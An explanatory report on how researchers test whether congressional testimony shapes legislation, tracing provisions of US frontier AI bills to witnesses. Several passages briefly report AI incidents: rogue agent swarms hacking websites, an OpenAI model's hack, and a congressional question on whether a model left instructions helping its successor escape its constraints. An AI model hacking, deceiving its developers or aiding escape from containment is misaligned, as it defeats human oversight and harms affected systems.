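To show that testimony changed a bill, a researcher has to work out what the bill would have said without it, which nobody can observe. Political scientists and lawyers have instead looked for signs of influence by comparing hearings with the text of bills on banking, nuclear waste and Native American affairs. Their methods range from plagiarism software to reading everything by hand, and each can go wrong in ways that would matter for AI bills.

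### Searching for copied words

Lerner (2017), in *Using Ideas As My Maps*, a doctoral dissertation, ran hearings and bills through WCopyfind, a program that universities use to catch plagiarism. The main subject was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which rewrote American financial regulation after the crisis of 2008. The method had five steps:

1. Lerner split the hearings into about 12,000 uninterrupted speeches and each version of the bill into its sections.
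2. A topic model estimated how much of each speech and section dealt with each of 60 topics.
3. WCopyfind looked for runs of at least five words that a speech shared with a section, allowing for small differences.
4. Lerner deleted matches that contained no idea, most of them the names of agencies and older laws.
5. Regressions showed which speakers and topics had the most matches left.

The deletions in step four would be essential for AI bills. Without them, testimony from any witness who named the "National Institute of Standards and Technology" would match many American AI bills, because the agency's name is six words long.

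Lerner's showcase example concerns credit ratings. At a hearing in the Congress before Dodd-Frank, a speaker named Bill Foster proposed a three-digit rating in which each digit would give the risk of default under a different level of market stress. He defined extreme stress as a 50% fall in asset prices and a 10% rise in unemployment. A section of the bill describes a three-digit rating with the same two figures, which two people are unlikely to have invented separately. But a physicist named Bill Foster was then a member of the House. If he was the speaker, the example shows a legislator's idea reaching a bill, not a witness's. Members of Congress made 38% of the speeches in the Dodd-Frank collection, so a match between a speech and a bill need not involve an outside witness.

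The odds that a speech shared any wording with the bill were about two-thirds higher if the speaker was an academic, although this advantage was not statistically clear in one of Lerner's four models. People who lived around Washington had more of their wording reused, and campaign donors did not clearly differ from anyone else. Lerner describes a variable for business speakers but reports no result for it, so we can't tell from the study whether academics' speeches were more likely than theirs to share wording with the bill.

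Speeches on topics that Lerner considered complex, such as risk management and enforcement, also had more matches than speeches on simpler topics. Lerner attributes this to members borrowing from experts when a problem is beyond their own knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the bill's sections on complex topics tended to be longer, which gave speeches on those topics more text to match.

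Lerner then applied the method to three more financial laws.

| Law | What it did | Hearings | Speeches | Speeches with reused wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (1999) | Let banks, insurers and securities firms combine | 2 | 244 | 40 (16%) |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Tightened company accounting after the Enron scandal | 8 | 838 | 70 (8%) |
| Troubled Asset Relief Program (2008) | Let the Treasury buy up to $700 billion of bad assets | 12 | 2,076 | 49 (2%) |
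| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Overhauled financial regulation | 63 | 7,353 | 500 (7%) |

Only 6% of all these speeches shared any wording with the law. Lerner had expected the 2008 programme to come last because its central task was simple. Congress also passed it about two weeks after the Treasury proposed it, which left witnesses little time to influence it. Across the four laws, speeches about inspection and oversight were the most strongly linked with reuse. If AI bills follow the same pattern, witnesses' wording is more likely to appear in the clauses on audits and inspectors than in the decision to regulate.

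Lerner also reports 158,113 "reused ideas" for Dodd-Frank, an average of 316 for every speech with a match, which is more than one speech could contain. The program probably counted a phrase again each time it recurred in another section or draft, so the percentages in the table are safer to use than the totals.

It is harder to tell whether the wording passed from the testimony to the bill or the other way. Most of the Dodd-Frank hearings took place when a draft was already public, so a match could mean that the drafters copied a witness's phrase or that the witness quoted the bill to attack it. Lerner accepts that the method cannot find where an idea began. The method also misses influence that leaves no shared wording. A witness on AI might ask for "independent audits" and get a clause on "third-party assessments", or might persuade the committee to delete a licensing rule, which would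 leave nothing in the final text to match.

### Asking an AI model to judge influence

Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026), in *From Debate to Statute*, tried to solve both problems by comparing a bill before and after a hearing and looking for shared ideas instead of shared words. Ordinary software first lists every difference between the two versions. An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, then groups these edits into policy changes and labels each change technical, political, structural or symbolic. Next, it matches each speech to any changes it is relevant to. Finally, it reads all the relevant speeches on a change together and gives each speech three scores.

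| Score | Timing | Contribution | Correspondence with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Did not discuss the issue | Nothing new | None |
| 1 | Late or redundant | Minor elaboration | Loosely related |
| 2 | Early in the discussion | Significant evidence | Clear alignment |
| 3 | First to raise the issue | Critical information | Direct match |

Multiplying the three scores gives a weight between 0 and 27. Suppose a witness is the first to propose that AI developers report serious incidents within 72 hours and brings significant evidence that this would work. If the revised bill contains the same deadline, the weight would be 3 × 2 × 3 = 18. A witness who only agreed with others would get 0 for contribution and therefore 0 overall, however closely the bill matched the testimony.

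The team tried this on a 2017 bill that would have revived a planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada and allowed interim storage elsewhere. It compared nine changes to the bill with 112 speeches from a hearing on 26 September that year. The AI model classified 96 of the 1,008 possible pairs of a speech and a change as relevant, all of them involving technical changes. It found some correspondence in 82 of the 96. In 45 of those 82 (55%), the speaker seemed to have influenced how the committee framed the problem. Only one pair involved copied language, so a search for shared wording would have missed nearly all of the correspondence.

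Two speeches got the full 27 points. In one, a witness named Tubb suggested allowing interim storage once a decision on a permanent repository was imminent. In the other, a state official named O'Donnell insisted that interim storage must not relieve the government of its duty to dispose of the waste. Bosley and colleagues conclude that the case supports Krehbiel's and Habermas's accounts of hearings but provides no support for Mayhew's. They also warn that one bill proves little and that the scores still need validation. They plan to compare the scores with human coders' judgments and other signs of influence, such as citations of testimony in committee reports.

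A more basic problem is that the committee had voted on its changes three months before the hearing. ProPublica's timeline shows that the committee amended the bill and approved it by 49 votes to 4 on 28 June 2017, and a letter from the committee in the Congressional Record (2018) confirms the date. One set of amendments, from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2017), is time-stamped 11.58 p.m. the night before. Two days after the vote, RadWaste Monitor's *House Panel Passes Bill to Jump-Start Nuclear Waste Storage* (2017) reported that the amended bill had reversed the conditions for interim storage, the subject of Tubb's testimony.

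The September witnesses almost certainly did not influence the reported version of the bill, and they could have read it before they spoke. A committee normally reports the text it has already voted for. The introduced and reported versions seem to fall on either side of the hearing because the committee did not file its formal report until October.

The study accidentally tested its method on a case where the right answer was close to zero, and the AI model still found 14 pairs with high impact. The model can match a speech to a similar change in the bill and identify who spoke first within a hearing, but it can't detect that the change came before all the speeches unless someone checks the dates. A stronger model would probably match ideas better, but it would make the same mistake if given the same two versions of the bill.

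The article's results are also hard to use for comparing the influence of different kinds of witness. One table lists Tubb, the top-scoring witness, at the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, and another lists Tubb at Southern Company, an electricity utility, so Tubb could count as either civil society or industry. The article also labels four of the seven speakers named in its results as members of Congress, although the team set out to measure the influence of outside witnesses.

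The finding that only technical changes attracted relevant testimony also depends on the AI model's labels. The model labeled as technical a rule on whether the government could store its waste at an interim site before anyone had decided about Yucca Mountain. Many people in Nevada would surely call that rule political. AI bills would raise the same difficulty, because a threshold of computing power can look technical and still determine which companies have to obey the law.

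### Reading testimony by hand

The most convincing evidence that witnesses can change bills comes from *Beyond descriptive representation* (2022) by Kirsten Matoy Carlson, a law professor who has studied federal legislation on Native Americans. Carlson examined 266 bills from five Congresses between 1981 and 2006. Each had a referral hearing with at least one Native witness, meaning someone who identified as Native or spoke for a tribe or a Native organisation. Carlson coded every witness's affiliation and position on the bill and, for the 120 bills that Native witnesses had opposed, compared what they asked for with what the committee then changed.

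Opponents sought amendments to 85% of the bills they opposed, and committees amended half of those bills in response. Usually the changes satisfied only some of the opponents. In the early 1980s, a bill would have let the army acquire mineral rights from the Osage to complete a lake in Oklahoma. The Osage Tribal Council objected that the bill did not clearly state what the tribe had to give up, and the committee amended it to the council's satisfaction. This case is unusually clear because the people who owned the rights made a specific objection and the amendment answered it, a standard that few claims about AI witnesses can meet.

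Opposition from Native witnesses also affected whether bills passed, but mainly when it was unanimous. The estimated chance of enactment was 25.5% if none of them opposed the bill, 23.5% if they were divided, and 7.1% if they all opposed it. The last figure could plausibly be anything from 0 to 16.7%, because only about 31 bills faced united opposition. AI companies have often been divided, as IBM and OpenAI were over a new agency. If the same pattern held for them, opposition from half the industry would reduce a bill's chances much less than opposition from all of it.

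*Statutes and Special Interests* (Carlson 2025) compares testimony with the amendments that individual members proposed. It covers 2,137 witnesses at referral hearings on 108 bills from two of the same Congresses. Some of the amendments used language similar or identical to the testimony, which Carlson considers compelling evidence that advocates had persuaded members to introduce them. Bills were also much more likely to become law when advocates had influence at the hearing stage. The earlier study similarly found that Congress was more likely to enact a bill with Native opponents if a committee had amended it in response to them.

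This link with enactment is harder to interpret than the matching language. A committee can amend a bill at markup only if the bill gets that far, so the amended bills had already advanced further than many of the others. Sponsors also have more reason to negotiate over a bill they expect to pass. Concessions to witnesses may have helped these bills pass, but some would have passed anyway.

Native nations also differ from most groups that testify on AI because they are governments with treaty rights, and Congress has a specific constitutional power over their affairs. An AI campaign group has no comparable claim on a committee's attention. The method would still transfer well. A human reader can recognise a deleted clause as a concession and tell a real request from a passing remark, which plagiarism software cannot.

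### When the person who picks the witnesses also writes the bill

Hand coding does not remove the selection problem, because a chair's views can still determine both who testifies and what the bill says. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* illustrates the problem with a study of House hearings on environmental protection from 1988 to 2014. Hearings on a specific bill had about one more environmental group among their witnesses than other hearings did. The researchers conclude that committees turn to groups with expertise when they write a law.

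Their own example suggests another explanation. In July 2011 a House committee considered bills to protect tigers, apes, turtles and other animals, and four of the six witnesses came from environmental organisations. Two months later the same committee held a hearing on oil drilling in an Alaskan wildlife refuge, with no bill under consideration, and heard from a much wider range of interests. A committee considering conservation bills will probably invite conservationists, and any law that results will protect wildlife whatever the witnesses say.

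An invented example shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose that testimony has no effect, and that Congress holds 100 hearings on AI, half under chairs who favour light-touch regulation and half under strict chairs. Light-touch chairs usually pick panels with an industry majority, and 10% of their hearings lead to a rule requiring developers to test their models. Strict chairs rarely pick such panels, and 60% of their hearings lead to the rule.

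| Chair | Hearings with an industry majority | Of these, led to a testing rule | Other hearings | Of these, led to a testing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch | 40 | 4 (10%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Strict | 10 | 6 (60%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| **All** | **50** | **10 (20%)** | **50** | **25 (50%)** |

The rows above the bottom one show that the panel made no difference to the chance of a testing rule under either kind of chair. In the bottom row, the chance is 20% with an industry majority, compared with 50% without one, only because light-touch chairs held most of the hearings with an industry majority.

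Comparing only hearings whose chairs have similar views on AI would fix this, but researchers can't look up a chair's private views. The chair's party is a poor substitute. If each party in the example had 25 hearings of each kind, with panels and results in the same proportions, the false gap would still be 30 points within each party. This is a realistic worry because Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, both Republicans, chose very different panels.

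The error can also make testimony look less influential than it was. A strict chair may summon executives to question them about an accident, then write a tough bill. Industry-heavy panels would then appear to produce strict laws, even if the executives had succeeded in softening them.

### What a sound test on AI bills would need

A sound test would start with two versions of the same bill, one from before the hearing and one the committee wrote after it. The NO FAKES Act meets this condition, but no text of the GUARD Act is available from before the hearing with the bereaved parents. For exploratory hearings like that one, a published framework or an earlier bill by the same member may be the best substitute. The researcher would also have to establish when members agreed to each change, not just when the committee filed its report.

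Researchers also need to check the matching for false positives. They could deliberately match testimony to changes that members had made before the hearing, as happened by accident with the nuclear waste bill. Any influence the method finds there is an estimate of how much it would find by chance. Human coders could also judge each match without knowing whether the testimony or the change came first.

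The hardest requirement is that the panels differ for reasons other than the preferences of the bill's author. Bosley and colleagues suggest looking for bills that House and Senate committees consider at the same time in identical or similar form, since the two committees often hear different witnesses. This would hold the starting text constant, but the committees would still have different chairs. A chair who wanted a weaker bill could both invite more companies and write in more exemptions.

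Accidents such as a witness falling ill or missing a flight would help more, because the committee may then hear nobody on that point. Refusals are less useful, because a company is more likely to turn down a hearing that it expects to go badly. The abolition of the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 changed who testified at two committees for reasons unrelated to any particular bill, and someone could follow the effects into the laws those committees wrote. The best test would be for a chair to list more acceptable witnesses than the panel could hold and fill one seat from the list at random. Over many hearings, any consistent difference in the bills would then be due to the witness. No committee is known to have tried this, and a chair who cares about the result has little reason to.

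Comparing oral testimony with written submissions would help separate the effect of what a witness asked for from the effect of asking in person. For example, two groups might want the same protection for whistleblowers, but only one gets to speak. If committees adopt speakers' requests no more often than the same requests made in writing, the choice of witnesses matters less than the campaigns over it imply. Britain is a good place to test this because committees publish both kinds of evidence, though the outcome would usually be a recommendation, which ministers can reject. Committees may also invite people whose submissions they already like, so the fairest comparison would be between those who narrowly got a seat and those who narrowly missed one, which would require the staff's shortlists.

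Finally, a study needs enough laws to compare. Suppose testing rules followed 20% of hearings where most witnesses came from industry and 30% of the others. By the standard formula, a researcher would need about 290 hearings of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so for now a study of federal bills would have to use the versions that committees approve instead. American states have enacted many more AI laws and could supply a larger sample, though their rules for hearings differ and some committees publish only video.

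Nobody seems to have run a test like this on AI bills. Researchers have counted the witnesses at AI hearings and analysed their language, but they have not combined dated versions of bills with panels that differ for reasons unrelated to the bill author's views. Cost is no longer a major obstacle to the text matching, which Bosley and colleagues put at five to ten cents for each pair of a hearing and a bill. Researchers would still have to ask the people who were there when the committee changed its mind and why it invited each witness.

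## Which provisions of US frontier AI bills can be traced to witnesses?

Comparing dates can rule out some claims of influence without interviews, as it did for the nuclear waste bill. If a provision appeared only after the testimony, it could have come from the witness or from anyone else making the same argument. Three ideas have left enough of a public record to check this way: licences for powerful models, protection for whistleblowers, and pre-emption, where a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws.

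### Licences and an AI agency

At the hearing of 16 May 2023, Sam Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", according to a memo by the law firm Akin Gump (2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what reforms they would make, Altman put a new licensing agency first, followed by safety standards and independent audits. Gary Marcus preferred a safety review like the one for new drugs, plus an agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery saw no need for a new agency.

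The table compares these requests with the bills and proposals that came later.

| Source | What it covers | Who would oversee it | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Models above a capability threshold | New agency | Tests and a licence |
| Marcus, May 2023 | AI meant for wide use | Cabinet-level body | Safety review |
| Montgomery, May 2023 | High-risk uses | Existing regulators | Impact assessment |
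| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Powerful general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Independent oversight body | Licence |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Advanced AI | Department of Energy | Federal testing programme |
| Schiff's MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Advanced models | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Government approval |

Richard Blumenthal's opening remarks in May 2023 give a rough idea of what he wanted before the witnesses spoke. He called for companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, and for limits or bans on the most dangerous uses. Akin Gump's summary of the remarks doesn't mention a licence or an agency. On 8 September, he and Josh Hawley published a short framework for legislation whose first proposal was a licensing regime run by an independent body, with GPT-4 as an example of the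 models it would cover.

That was a real change in the direction Altman had proposed, but other members of Congress had similar ideas. Lindsey Graham told the witnesses he wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licences. He was working with Elizabeth Warren on a bill, published that July, to license the largest online platforms. Peter Welch said he had introduced a bill in 2022 to create a digital platform commission, and Representative Ted Lieu had called for an AI agency in a newspaper article in January 2023.

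Witnesses who proposed the agency were therefore repeating an existing idea. Licences for the most capable models are more likely to have entered Congress's plans through a hearing, although Altman had also met senators privately and could have argued for them then. Brad Smith testified in favour of licences four days after the framework came out, so his testimony can't have been the source. But Microsoft had already called for licensing highly capable models in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which Smith presented in May 2023, and the senators could have got the idea from that.

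Blumenthal and Hawley never turned the framework into a bill. On 29 September 2025 they introduced a different one, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Energy Department run a programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes. Developers would have to take part before they could deploy a model, and could face fines of at least $1 million a day if they didn't. The bill would create neither a licence nor a new agency. The testing requirement is close to a licence in one respect, but developers would not have to pass the tests.

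By then, some industry leaders who favoured regulation were also asking for milder rules than licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted Congress to require developers of powerful models to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release. It notes that this was not an endorsement of the bill.

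A year later the two senators were still asking their leaders for a vote. They argued in their letter that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into websites had removed any doubts about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley gave Roll Call another reason, which was that the administration was already doing some testing informally and he wanted "a little more process around it".

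Licensing returned on 3 December 2026, when Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress gives the example of OpenAI, which limited a new model to a small group of partners in summer 2026 at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

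Schiff's bill closely matches Altman's 2023 proposal. But in May 2025 Altman had told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The government's own actions gave Schiff a much more recent model, so the 2023 testimony is at most a distant influence.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Helen Toner, William Saunders and Margaret Mitchell all asked Blumenthal's subcommittee in September 2024 to protect AI company employees who report dangers. Saunders wanted these employees to have legal protection and "a clear point of contact", according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. Blumenthal had just summarised the framework, listing licences, an oversight body, watermarks on AI content and liability for harm, but not whistleblower protection. He invited the witnesses to suggest improvements.

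Eight months later, on 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, who had been at the hearing, were among its first cosponsors. The bill would stop companies from punishing staff who report a violation of the law, a failure to deal with a serious danger to public safety, or a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal AI technology.

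The clause on theft closely fits Saunders's testimony that employees could easily have stolen OpenAI's models, which he said foreign adversaries would want. Few provisions in federal AI bills match a witness's account this well.

But the argument was already public. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Saunders, had published an open letter asking for a right to warn people about AI risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had said a memo about weak security contributed to his dismissal. In August, Grassley had written to Altman about agreements that might stop employees from speaking to regulators. California's legislature had also passed a bill that protected whistleblowers, though the governor vetoed it after the hearing.

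So the witnesses repeated an idea that Grassley, the bill's eventual author, was already pursuing. Saunders may well have influenced the bill, but he could have done that through the open letter. The hearing's most likely contribution was to persuade other senators to sign on to the bill.

A later proposal, the Great American AI Act, would protect fewer people. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published it as a discussion draft in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft's whistleblower section covers employees who lawfully report violations of federal AI laws. An employee who reported the kind of security flaw Saunders described might have no protection unless the flaw broke one of those laws. The section resembles California's 2025 law on frontier AI and a bill passed in Illinois, but it omits their requirements that companies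 tell staff about their rights and let them report concerns anonymously inside the company.

Insiders had a quicker effect in September 2026, when they went to the public. Solender reported that several bipartisan efforts to regulate AI appeared within a week of warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that OpenAI then fired three employees, one of whom believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's interests. Campaigners were still asking Congress for whistleblower protections that month, two years after Saunders testified.

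### Blocking state AI laws

On 21 May 2025 a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI regulation and American leadership. R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* lists four witnesses:

- Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce
- Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank
- Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, an investment firm
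- Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, called by the Democrats

Kak planned to argue that states were the only defence against abuses by large technology companies while Congress did nothing. In their hearing memo for members, Republican staff asked to what extent a "patchwork" of state laws was undermining American competitiveness, and how the EU's AI Act served as "a cautionary tale for overregulation". The questions left little room for a witness who thought that state laws were useful or that the EU had done something right.

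Thierer called in his testimony for a "learning period moratorium" on excessive AI regulation by the states. The committee had already approved a ten-year moratorium on 14 May, a week before the hearing. Its Republicans had published the text on 11 May as part of a large tax and spending bill, which the House passed the morning after the hearing.

Testimony at the hearing therefore repeated an existing provision. Thierer had been arguing for a learning period since 2024, so he may have influenced the moratorium through his writing. A senator had also asked Altman about a ten-year learning period on 8 May, three days before the House text appeared. The episode fits Mayhew's account of hearings as position taking. Members could still have used the testimony to defend the moratorium when the bill reached the Senate.

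The moratorium met resistance in the Senate from the start. Blackburn objected to it at the hearing with Martina McBride, held on the same day as the House hearing. Supporters offered to cut it from ten years to five, but the Senate removed it almost unanimously on 1 July. Most of the House panel had favored the moratorium, so a study that looked only at the House bill would find that the panel predicted the outcome, even though the provision later failed in the Senate.

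#### Later attempts

Republicans tried again that autumn to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, through the annual defence bill. Congress passed the bill in December 2025 without the moratorium. It did include some provisions on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, which Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* calls "very limited guardrails". President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws the same month.

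The next version, the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, was narrower. It would have blocked state laws for three years, and only those that specifically regulated the development of AI models. States could still regulate how companies offered and used the technology. The line between the two is hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that required changes to a model's training might not.

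Few safety campaigners liked this compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted one group's view that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would still block state laws on AI development for three years. Some Democrats objected. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, opposed pre-emption if the federal standard was too weak.

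By December, Trahan had revised the bill, and neither her version nor the two main rival proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Congress had moved much closer to Kak's position than to those of the other three witnesses, but nothing suggests that Kak's testimony caused the change. Other events in the meantime included a series of AI security incidents and an election that Democrats won.

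### The frontier AI proposals of 2026

Members of Congress made several broad proposals on frontier AI in the second half of 2026. The table lists the main ones beside similar requests witnesses had made earlier. It also includes the kill switch bill, which is much narrower but shows how an incident can lead to a bill.

| Proposal | Main rule | Similar request at an earlier hearing | More direct source |
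|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran, 23 July) | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems | Emergency brakes on AI that controls infrastructure (Smith) | A hack by an OpenAI model |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan, 23 July; later revised by Trahan) | Safety plans, incident reports and outside assessments | Independent audits (Altman, Toner, Saunders) | State laws |
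| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar, September) | Ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | A cabinet-level body, but no ban (Marcus) | Open letters |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, outline 19 November) | Government tests and safety standards | Tests before and during internal use (Hobbhahn) | Security incidents and experts' warnings |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff, 3 December) | Approval before release | Licences (Altman) | The administration's own practice |

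No committee seems to have held a hearing on the text of any of these by 4 December. The original FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no later action. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and Schiff's bill was a day old. The House Science Committee held an AI hearing on 1 December, but it was about how AI was "Improving American Lives". That week, members of both chambers questioned Jensen Huang of Nvidia at hearings about chips reaching China, according to Hashim and colleagues.

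#### Wording from Sacramento

The FRONTIER Act's definitions are the best evidence of where it came from. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's 2025 law, SB 53, has the same phrase and figures, so Lerner's plagiarism software would probably find a long match between the two texts.

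The revisions to the federal text also brought it closer to the state laws. In June, the draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, and its list of reportable safety incidents left out models that deceive their developers. The Future of Privacy Forum noted both as differences from the state laws. The bill introduced in July removed both differences, and its clause on deception follows California's almost word for word. The move from draft to bill took seven weeks (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject.

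The bill would also make the largest developers hire a licensed organisation to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. The government would license these assessors, whereas under Altman's plan it would license the models. The assessors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be too dangerous. Altman, Toner and Saunders had all asked for some form of outside audit or testing, but states had drafted much of the detail. Illinois lawmakers had recently passed a requirement for audits, and Virginia had considered licensing the auditors.

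Witnesses may have influenced the FRONTIER Act indirectly, through the states. California's law drew on a report by experts the governor had appointed, and the state legislature also held hearings. Tracing the federal definitions further back would require studying who testified at those hearings.

#### Incidents

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill switch bill after a hack by an OpenAI model (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill would require developers of AI models to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*). The idea dates back to at least May 2023, when a Microsoft paper proposed brakes for AI that runs infrastructure. Smith repeated the proposal at the September hearing. California's vetoed bill of 2024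 would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Lieu and Moran's bill covers models regardless of what they control, so it is closer to the California bill than to Smith's testimony.

The same incident, which also involved the AI company Hugging Face, nearly changed the FRONTIER Act too. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models and pushed for the committee to amend the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Members were also seeking information in writing. Stanciuc reported that one of the 23 questions they sent to OpenAI in August was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. So a containment rule could have entered the bill without any witness testifying about it.

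#### The SAFE AI Act

In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts" made the bill urgent. He invited more advice from experts and safety leaders before the sponsors finished the text. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before their release or internal use. It would also let the government limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities.

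Two parts of the draft resemble testimony from Hawley's hearing on rogue agents, held seven weeks before the outline came out. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. This would help victims in the cases that worried Paul Ohm, where prosecutors can't prove intent. The draft also provides for tests before internal use, which is close to what Marius Hobbhahn recommended.

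Of the provisions in the 2026 proposals, these two are the most likely to owe something to a witness. The dates make some influence possible, but both ideas were older than the hearing. Hawley already favoured making AI companies liable when he chose the panel, and Toner had asked Congress to clarify liability in 2024. The FRONTIER Act had covered developers' decisions about internal use since July. Ohm and Hobbhahn also testified to a Senate subcommittee, whereas House members wrote the SAFE AI Act.

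The outline also matches a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups sent to the Senate on 16 September. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal "floor" that states could build on. Jacobs described her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", but the phrase is so common in arguments over state powers that it is weak evidence of a link.

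Morgan Plummer of the same organisation made similar requests at the House Oversight hearing on 2 December, almost two weeks after the outline appeared. If the SAFE AI Act passes in 2027, anyone who compares it with his testimony will find most of what he asked for in the law, but the sponsors had already proposed those provisions before he testified, and his organisation had already requested them in writing.

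#### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The department matches the cabinet-level organisation Marcus requested in May 2023. Nothing else connects the two proposals, and anyone who wanted a powerful regulator might propose the same thing.

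The ban seems to have come from outside the hearings. The open letter of March 2023 had called for a pause, and another in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Two of Blumenthal's witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, supported versions of the idea by signing both letters, but they did so as campaigners. Sanders was still calling for a pause and a ban in late 2026, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

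#### Drafts from companies and earlier bills

Companies can also draft bills themselves. Anthropic had circulated one to lawmakers before Politico published a leaked copy in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The three main proposals in December all went further than Anthropic's draft, so the draft had not determined what was proposed, at least in public. Roll Call reported that a separate Senate bill, which John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating, grew out of one that a committee had approved in the previous Congress. The two senators had not yet published their bill.

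Schiff describes the sources of his ideas in general terms. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, many of them in California, and called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Some of those people may have testified somewhere, but a senator from California can also meet them outside hearings, so he could have heard the idea elsewhere.

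### When the witnesses all agreed

If testimony strongly affected legislation, the effect should be clearest when witnesses with different interests want the same thing, as they did at the May 2023 hearing. Graham asked whether everyone agreed that Congress should avoid repeating the mistakes of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Altman, Montgomery and Marcus all said yes.

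Four weeks later Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny that protection to companies whose AI generates harmful content. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a formal vote, which needs the consent of every senator present. Ted Cruz objected, and the bill went no further, even though OpenAI, IBM and one of the industry's best-known critics had all rejected the old approach to liability. These witnesses had endorsed a general aim but not the bill's wording, and Altman had told Senator Dick Durbin that he did not know what the right liability rules were.

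Transparency has had even broader support. Montgomery wanted companies to disclose what data they used and how their models performed, Marcus compared the idea to nutrition labels, and all four former insiders asked for some version of it in 2024. Several states now require it of frontier developers, but Congress still doesn't. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which is selective and was updated in August, lists only one enacted law, the Take It Down Act on intimate images.

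The obstacle in 2026 was the people who control what reaches a vote. In September, Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-regulate", and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no proposal ready for the floor. Trump was calling the danger a hoax. Cruz, whose committee would handle much of any Senate bill, told Roll Call that the committee was working hard on a possible AI markup, but the question was whether the parties could agree.

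## How much influence on AI bills bypasses public hearings?

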